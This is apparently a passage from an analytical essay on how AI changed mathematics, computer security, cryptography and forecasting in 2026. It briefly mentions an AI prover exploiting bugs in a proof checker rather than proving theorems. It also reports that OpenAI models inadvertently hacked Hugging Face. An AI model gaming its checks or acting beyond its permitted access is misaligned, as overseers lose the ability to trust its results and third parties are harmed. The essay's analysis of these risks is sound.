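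Matrix multiplication looks more promising, because AI models spend most of their computing time on it. OpenAI's October method needs about *n*^2.25 steps to multiply large matrices with *n* rows, down from about *n*^2.37. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can get the exponent below 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected any proof of this kind to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. But these step counts leave out a constant factor, which was so large in the earlier record-holding methods that nobody used them on real computers. The new method may have the same defect.

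Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions the hope that AI mathematics will speed up medicine and engineering. It may well do so, but slowly. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* points out that people never used electricity directly, only through appliances that someone else had to invent. Most theorems are even further from practical use than the principles of electromagnetism were.

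### Why mathematics came early

In the simplest version of Karnofsky's sketch for training PASTA, a panel of human judges would watch the AI do research and rate how much it was advancing science. He called this wildly impractical and suggested training other AIs to spot errors or recognise original work.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, accepting the theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. A company can therefore give a model thousands of problems, check its attempts without anyone reading the proofs, and adjust the model so that it reasons more like it did in the successful ones. Developers have no comparable automatic check for training a model to write good history or choose good research questions.

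A reliable judge also makes it worthwhile to use more computing power on a single problem. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, explains that models give better answers when they use more time and computation. Researchers call this *test-time* or *inference-time scaling*, as opposed to using more computation in training. An earlier example is AlphaGo Zero, which was superhuman at Go when it could search through possible moves before playing, but not without that search (Stanford CS224R lecture slides, 2026).

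A language model can use the extra computation to reason for longer, trying another approach when one fails. Its developers can also run many attempts at once. If each attempt independently has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. For a model that finds a proof in one of every thousand attempts on average, this chance is about 63% with a thousand attempts and over 99% with five thousand.

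Those five thousand attempts produce about five correct proofs and 4,995 wrong ones, many of which will look convincing. A computer can pick out the five using Lean, but experts working without it might need years to find them, which would make the extra attempts nearly worthless. This is probably the main reason fields with checkable answers have advanced so quickly.

Attempts by the same model are not really independent, however, and some problems need an idea that the model will never have by itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's contrast between OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, and Alpöge's months of guiding Claude. An expert's judgment still seems to have mattered a great deal for the hardest problem of the year.

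Checking worked well in practice. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within about a day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

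The last of these checks matters more now that AI writes the proofs, because a clever enough system might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to prove the theorem. When writing *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but AI had helped people find a series of bugs in Lean and similar programs. Breitner therefore built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this by unpacking every definition in the statement.

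### What happened to the mathematicians

When OpenAI released its October results, almost nobody understood the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture and is married to Aaronson, told him the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and was impossible to follow without AI's help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts managed to understand the proof of the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson expects that doing the same for Alpöge's proof will take years.

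Some mathematicians have started racing AI to publish. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human proof of the same hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

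The effect on younger people may last longer. In October, three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 doctoral students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. DeepTech adds that more than three quarters were losing motivation because AI was advancing so fast. Among those who used AI for research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription.

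Romero (2026) goes too far in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* by taking the survey as a sign that the field is dying. The questionnaire spread from one department to others, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it, and people who are now less likely to stay may still do so. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, so they don't reflect the shock of the Unique Games and Riemann proofs.

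By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, AI has probably become narrowly transformative in mathematics, since it is hard to imagine the field going back to how it worked in 2025. This still has little direct effect on who holds power, but the indirect effect could be larger. If most young mathematicians leave the field, fewer people will be able to explain what AI has proved or notice when a formal statement is subtly wrong, and everyone else will depend more on the companies that own the models.

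### Why laboratories are slower

A biologist with a good idea has to grow the cells, run the experiment and often repeat it when something goes wrong. Better reasoning can improve the experiment's design, but a three-week cell culture will still take three weeks. Trials in people take even longer. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to wait five years or accept a less certain answer. Regulators then take time to decide whether to approve the drug.

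If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested ideas will pile up. But AI could also help scientists choose which ideas to test, which would let them make more discoveries with the same number of experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in twenty turns out to be right. It makes six discoveries a year. If AI predicts results well enough that one in five of the chosen hypotheses is right, the same laboratory makes 24 discoveries a year without running experiments any faster. The gain is limited, though, because a laboratory that tests 120 hypotheses a year cannot confirm more than 120.

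Simulation could replace some experiments where the theory is good enough, as it often is in engineering. Biology is harder to simulate because a living body has so many interacting parts that nobody fully understands. Robotic laboratories could run day and night, but they need buildings, supplies, repairs and a dexterity that robots still lack outside carefully arranged settings. So AI will probably transform chemistry and biology unevenly, starting with work that is quick to test and easy to automate.

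Science is difficult partly because it requires skills that scientists learn by working beside someone who already has them. Papers often leave out the small adjustments that make a procedure work. This frustrates honest researchers, but it has also helped protect the world from people who might want to make a biological weapon and have never worked in a laboratory. AI that could coach any beginner through practical work, or automated laboratories that took orders from anyone, would weaken that protection while speeding up medical research. Safety tests of AI need to cover both theory and practical work, because they are separate barriers.

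### When discoveries change who holds power

Nuclear fission shows how much work it can take to turn a discovery into power. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists around the world could read about it within weeks. The United States built the first atomic bomb six and a half years later, and Germany never built one. The United States was first partly because it could spare more than 100,000 workers and enormous factories, which its rivals could not.

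If AI makes discoveries easy, industrial capacity may matter even more. Suppose two countries have equally good AI scientists, but one can build a new kind of battery or drone in a year and the other needs five. The same discovery then gives the first country a four-year lead. Rivals would get some warning, since it is hard to hide a large factory.

Scientific ability itself gives someone an advantage only if others lack it. In mathematics, the leading companies are very close to one another. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that the permanent, an algebraic quantity, takes far more arithmetic to compute than the closely related determinant. This had been a central open problem since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Published results also help rivals. While working on the invariant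 subspace problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month and had a proof nine days later.

But both companies chose to publish, as mathematicians normally do. Anthropic had the invariant subspace proof for 18 days before anyone outside the company knew, and nothing forced it to publish then. A company that found a much cheaper way to make chips would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and an army that found a way to track submarines would have even stronger reasons. AI discoveries in such fields would therefore probably be shared less widely than those in mathematics have been.

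New drugs, materials and energy sources could eventually change the world far more than any theorem has, but most of them need trials or factories first. A discovery could shift power much sooner if it can be used immediately and is more valuable while nobody else knows about it. Better methods for training AI and newly found flaws in software and ciphers are examples.

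## AI that finds and exploits flaws in software and ciphers

In 2026, AI became so good at finding flaws in software and ciphers that companies and governments changed what they did. In April, Anthropic withheld its best model from the public. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In December, the US government told the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their encryption sooner than planned.

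Computer security is therefore arguably the first area where AI changed how states and firms behave. But people can respond strongly to a danger that never arrives, so these responses alone do not show that AI has transformed anything.

### Why this ability can act quickly

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner does not want, such as read private files. An *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of the mistake, and a *patch* is a change to the program that fixes it.

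Most AI capabilities have large effects only after many people adopt them, but an exploit needs only one group to use it. If a million servers run the flawed program, that group may be able to reach all of them from one office without the owners' agreement. The ability to find and exploit flaws can therefore have large effects within days of being developed.

AI also got good at this work early, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, much as it can check a proof. Speed helps defenders too, since a developer can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every user.

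### Finding, patching and attacking

When someone finds a flaw, the developer writes a patch and users install it, while attackers try to build an exploit before users have finished. Installation is often the slowest step. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, because their owners had not installed the patch.

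Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. Skilled people have usually needed some time to turn that clue into an exploit, and AI can shorten that time. Suppose that half of the remaining users update each week. About 5% of users are then still exposed to an exploit that takes 30 days to build, compared with about 91% if it takes one day.

The second case has become plausible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them, so ordinary users could not have installed them in time.

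The same model can help both defenders and attackers because finding a flaw is the same task whether the goal is to report it or exploit it. This makes it very hard to train a model to be good only at defense.

Equal tools can favor attackers, who need only one flaw that defenders have missed. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw 90% of the time. If their successes are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one flaw that defenders missed is 1 − 0.91^50, or about 99%. But attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can then fix most of the flaws an attacker would have found, so a head start matters much more than a slightly better tool.

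### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start in April 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model and its tests, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Its main worry was security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in existing code, and had never before published a model card without selling the model.

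InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision to withhold the model unusual. Anthropic instead gave access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, so that its members could strengthen existing code before others had a similar tool. The members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the vendor WaveSpeed. WaveSpeed also quotes Anthropic's eventual goal of letting its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

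The decision meant that Anthropic gave up sales of its best model. It also brought the company a lot of publicity, and one could suspect that a company has something to gain by calling its own product too dangerous to sell. But OpenAI, its main rival, soon did something similar. In September, it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

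By then Anthropic had settled on selling two versions of one model. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, refuses high-risk security requests or passes them to other Claude models, while the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.1, relaxes those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Vetting the customer makes sense because the same request, such as to look for weaknesses in a server, can come from the server's owner or from someone planning to break into it.

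Restricting who can use a model does not prevent harm that the model causes on its own. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI's and Google's models told its developers about two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the warnings that followed. An attacker could run code on a server without logging in, then steal data, change the site or leave a hidden way back in. PHP core developer Gina Peter Banyard wrote that updating was the only real protection.

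Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the flaws. The patches came out on 21 October. Administrators around the world rushed to install them, and some took their sites offline in the meantime, as Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) described. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

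Many people feared that attackers with AI would break into a huge number of servers before their owners could update them. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A few days earlier, Arghire (2026) had reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that "mass activity" began shortly after the patches came out. Both accounts can be right if most of that activity was scans and failed attempts.

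This is encouraging evidence that the internet can withstand a very bad flaw when defenders find it first, but it is weaker evidence that attackers achieved nothing. They had at least four days before the patches, and an intruder who left a hidden way back in would have good reason to wait until people stop looking. Arghire also noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The emergency patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of older systems generally had to do more than install one update.

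AI's overall effect in this case is hard to judge. Without the AI-assisted audits, there might have been no emergency in October. But the flaws would still have been there, and a criminal group or a hostile government might have found them later and told nobody.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the thieves had hijacked an AI tool, which made it easy to treat the theft as proof of what AI can do for attackers.

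The tool belonged to Binance, however. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only novelty. The thieves had prepared for months and staged sham job interviews, none of which needed AI. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so large thefts of this kind were possible before the models of 2026.

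Counting every attack that involved AI would therefore exaggerate its importance. A more useful test is whether an attack would have failed, or cost much more, without AI. The Binance theft does not clearly pass that test, but it illustrates a different danger. When a company gives an AI agent access to its systems, thieves can hijack the agent.

### Weaknesses in ciphers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Strangers on the internet usually agree on a key with *public-key cryptography*, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. RSA, one of the oldest such systems, stays safe only while nobody can quickly find the two large primes that were multiplied to produce a number typically 617 digits long. Many newer systems rely on elliptic curves instead.

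A weakness in the mathematics behind a cipher is harder to fix than a mistake in one program, because it affects every program that relies on that mathematics, and the owners may have to switch to a different kind. Researchers have already developed replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve systems because a large quantum computer could break both. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved *post-quantum* systems that rest on other mathematical problems, and a slow worldwide switch to them had begun before AI became a concern.

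AI's first notable results in this area did not affect any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and receiver already share a key. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, since the world was still choosing its new cryptographic systems and could drop the weak ones.

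Later results were more worrying. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a joint statement with two other agencies. They disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA alone published a more alarming notice about "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

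One possible explanation is that the NSA's notice was for people who keep secrets for a long time. In the notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some messages will become readable too soon if the years they must stay secret plus the years the switch will take exceed the time until someone can break the old system. With a three-year switch, a message that must stay secret for 20 years is safe only if the old system lasts another 23. A card payment is much less of a concern because it hardly matters after a few years.

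On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their work. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm and kept their methods secret, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They also moved up the switch in their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

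Outsiders have to infer how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common version of RSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

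These accounts are compatible, because a system can become much weaker and still be safe to use. By the usual estimate, breaking RSA-2048 takes about 2^112 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 165 million years. If a discovery made the attack a million times faster, the same machine would still need 165 years, so no messages would be at immediate risk. But a further thousandfold improvement would cut the time to two months. This is why specialists take a partial result seriously long before anyone can use it.

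### Whether to slow the research

OpenAI was worried before the public warnings. In mid-November, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Faisal, who relays this from The Information, also summarises the New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

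VandeHei likewise reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but could not establish whether all of them had. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December. The companies' joint statement mentioned only tighter limits on access to the findings and new safeguards to stop their models from helping with attacks, not a request or a pause.

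Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued against slowing discovery in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports caution about publishing discoveries, since defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people trust a cipher after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cited this argument with approval. Neither Goldwasser nor the AI companies are neutral, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and they would rather not have a government pause.

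The argument is strong for the new post-quantum systems, because it is much better to find a hidden weakness in one of them before the whole world has switched to it. Anthropic tested this on 30 November, when it published AI-assisted research on the mathematics of lattices, which several of the new systems use. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need quantum computing of "astronomical proportions" to threaten anything in use.

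The argument is weaker for the old systems. RSA's replacement is already known, and nobody needs a working attack to install it. Further research would show how urgent the switch is, but it would also produce a result that a spy could steal. Companies could reasonably put off work on breaking the old systems until most users have switched, while continuing to test the new ones as hard as they can. Delay would help only if rivals were not about to make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests others could soon do so too.

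### A lead of six to seven months

An *open-weight* model is a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in security work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different methods, so the higher figure in October does not mean that the gap had widened.

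A company can monitor how customers use a closed model and cut them off, but it can't do either once someone has downloaded an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive security tasks it was given by the safety group SaferAI. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview therefore protects people only until an open model catches up. Six to seven months from April is October or November 2026, about when Epoch AI reported the Firefox results.

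Half a year is long enough for large companies to search the most widely used software and send patches to browsers and phones that update automatically, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding that there was little point in arguing about access to Mythos. But it is far too short for a hospital with an old scanner whose maker no longer supports it, and many organisations plan their computer budgets only once a year. In June, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline for dangerous AI-enabled attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

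Ciphers are harder still. Open models may take longer than seven months to match the unreleased models the companies used to find the weaknesses, because those are ahead of anything Epoch AI could compare. But even Anthropic and OpenAI, with their money and expertise, gave themselves until the first half of 2027 to finish switching, and most organisations will be slower.

### A transformation or an absorbable shock

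Firms and states had acted on AI for other reasons before they acted on it for security. Companies had spent enormous sums on data centres, and the United States had restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, both largely as bets on what AI would become. Some employers had probably begun hiring fewer young people because of what AI could already do, but they did so quietly and one at a time. OpenAI had also withheld a model before. In 2019 it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after seeing little.

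In 2026, by contrast, there were working exploits and weakened ciphers, and people with no AI models to sell confirmed some of the danger. British officials, for example, acknowledged the undisclosed cryptographic discovery but saw no immediate threat. The claim that AI first changed behaviour through security is therefore fairly convincing for states, but for firms it holds only for open, coordinated decisions, such as withholding a product.

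People can change their behaviour without changing the world much. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing programs that could not handle the year 2000. Few serious failures followed, partly because of that work, and almost nobody gained or lost power as a result.

Most of the evidence so far fits that pattern. Nobody had reported mass exploitation of PHP by the end of October. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found that experts agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. People responded by patching software and replacing ciphers, which they already knew how to do but now had to do faster. So by December 2026 AI had caused a serious shock to computer security, but large organisations were absorbing it.

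The effect on governments may last longer. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. For months, only a few companies and officials also knew about weaknesses in the world's encryption. The NSA both protects and breaks codes, so it has an obvious use for such knowledge, and no outsider could tell whether it had used it.

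The shock would become a transformation if someone broke a common cipher before most of the world had replaced it. Whoever broke it first could read years of recorded messages from governments, companies and private citizens, and switching to a new cipher afterwards would not make those messages secret again.

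## AI that changes how people form beliefs and reach decisions

An *epistemic transformation* would be a large, lasting change in how people find out what is true, decide what to do and reach agreements with one another. AI could change how people decide whom to trust when they can't check a claim themselves. On 2 December 2026, for example, people could read two official statements that seemed to disagree about whether encryption was still safe, but few could check the mathematics. They face the same problem with vaccines, wars and pension plans.

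### Infrastructure, tools and agents

In describing its epistemics-first path, Forethought compares AI to infrastructure rather than to a tool, which a person uses for a particular purpose, or an agent, which works towards a goal on its own. A reader who asks a chatbot to check an article is using a tool. AI would become infrastructure if every article came with an AI's note on its reliability, and voters, editors and ministers no longer wondered where the notes came from. People can stop using a tool when it gives them a bad answer, but they rarely inspect infrastructure, so a mistake in it could mislead millions of people before anyone checked.

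Forethought expects clumsy experiments first, then applications that, like social media, change how huge numbers of people interact without changing the balance of power much. Changes on the scale of literacy, computers or liberal democracy would come later. Literacy let people keep records, check a text for themselves and make contracts with strangers, which made many later institutions possible. Liberal democracy gave large groups a way to remove bad rulers without a war. Both took generations to spread, so the comparisons are more useful for judging how large the change could be than how fast it would happen.

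### The design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 technologies, in five groups, that near-term AI might make possible. Forethought hopes these proposals will inspire people to build real versions.

The first group helps the public judge what to believe. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains how *reliability tracking* would work. An AI would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened and the promises with what the person did. Readers might learn that a minister is reliable on trade but not on budgets. People could game the ratings by making only safe predictions or by deleting the ones that turned out wrong, so Forethought would track both tactics. A harder problem is that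 unreliable people would attack the ratings and might set up rival ones.

Assessing one person's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, so it makes most sense when many people will use the result. A note on a social media post would cost one to ten cents, which is almost nothing for a post with 10,000 readers. Flagging every misleading phrase as one person reads would cost much more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per sentence, an hour's reading would take 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates that this would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps hundreds.

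The next group of systems advises people while they are making a decision. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) compares these systems to angels on the shoulder. One would prepare the kind of briefing that takes a team of analysts days, covering who has a stake in the decision, what happened in similar cases and what nobody knows yet. Another would warn its user before a mistake, such as signing a contract without reading the cancellation clause. Forethought also describes "fallen angels", similar systems that restrict or manipulate people's choices. A user might struggle to tell the two apart, because both use detailed knowledge of the user and intervene while the user is deciding.

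Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes tools for understanding what is going on and what might happen next. With one, a user could ask about the future as easily as searching the web and get a probability as good as an expert forecaster's. Another would run a scenario hundreds of times, with AI playing each government or company, and report which early events made the most difference. Others would search public records and suggest why an organisation had acted as it did. Scenarios are the hardest of these to trust, because a coherent story can still be wrong and nobody can check one about 2030 until then.

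Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI facilitator for group decisions. It would interview up to 300 people in private, work out where they disagree, suggest a decision and revise it after complaints. The Habermas Machine, from 2024, already does a version of this. In a negotiation, each side could tell its secrets to a neutral AI mediator, which would look for a deal without revealing them to the other side.

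A mediator doesn't remove the temptation to lie. Suppose a seller would accept $80, a buyer would pay $100, and the mediator sets the price halfway between, at $90. If the seller claims to need $95, the price rises to $97.50. But if the buyer would pay only $90, the same lie prevents a deal that would have suited them both.

The last group, assurance, lets people prove a claim without revealing all the information behind it. An oversight body could have AI compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and alert a human only to serious mismatches. Forethought thinks such oversight could have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions over the British Post Office's Horizon computer system. The most ambitious version would work between countries that distrust each other.

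### An arms inspection that protects secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would require on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would reassure the inspecting country but also give it a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

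Suppose country A has 100 unexplained tremors in a year, and country B suspects that one of them was a test. An AI auditor of the kind Forethought describes might help with this dispute.

1. The two countries agree on the form of the answer, which is a list of the ten most suspicious tremors and a yes or no on whether the auditor saw enough to judge.
2. They install the auditor on a computer that both have examined, with no connection to the outside.
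3. Country A loads secret records, such as drilling logs, truck movements and readings from its own instruments. Country B loads its seismic data and satellite images.
4. The auditor looks for conflicts between the two sets and asks for anything missing, such as a week of absent drilling logs.
5. Both countries receive the answer and erase the data. Country B then sends inspectors to some of the ten sites.

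If Country B visited three of the 100 tremors at random, it would catch the test 3% of the time, and with seven visits, 7%. If the test is on the auditor's list, three visits chosen from that list would catch it 30% of the time. Country B would therefore learn much more from three visits guided by the list than from seven random ones.

Country A's secrets would be fairly safe even if B's spies had corrupted the auditor. A choice of ten tremors from 100, plus a yes or no, carries about 45 bits of information, roughly as much as six typed characters, which is too little to convey the design of a missile.

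Country A could still cheat by loading false records. They would have to fit B's seismic data, which A can't alter, but a state has plenty of people with the skills to do this. Forethought suggests that developers start with prototypes that try to detect a counterfeit environment. An auditor that issued verdicts would also need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly accused an honest country in 2% of its quarterly reviews, that country would have about a 55% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years.

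Trusting the computer may be the hardest part. For two decades, American inspectors x-rayed every container outside a Russian missile factory that was large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. But according to *If you can't trust, then verify*, the two countries never agreed in decades of talks on a chip design both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would hide something in it.

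*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes checking compliance with rules on AI itself in a data centre that both sides have verified. It estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with such rules in data centres within a few years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry will reach the security that states demand in arms control, so governments would probably have to pay for much of the work.

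### AI against expert forecasters

AI forecasting has better evidence than the rest of this vision, because most forecasting questions eventually get an answer. The forecasting site Metaculus gives the same questions to AI bots and to a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists how a team of the best bots has scored against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

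| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it is not evidence that the professionals are still better as a team. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than a team of the best ten, so a carelessly chosen AI forecaster may forecast poorly.

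A second, more controversial comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their answers. It also raises the possibility that the AI systems merely copy prediction markets. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

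Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by people, but its main point is sound, and the institute warns that the comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since almost disappeared. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest. That helped change the mind of de Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

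AI can also make people better forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%.

None of this means that AI can tell a government what to do, because policy decisions call for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if a minister cuts the police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested this about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

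Conditional forecasts can also mislead. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and continue afterwards, so the opposition's victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. The institute is studying causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

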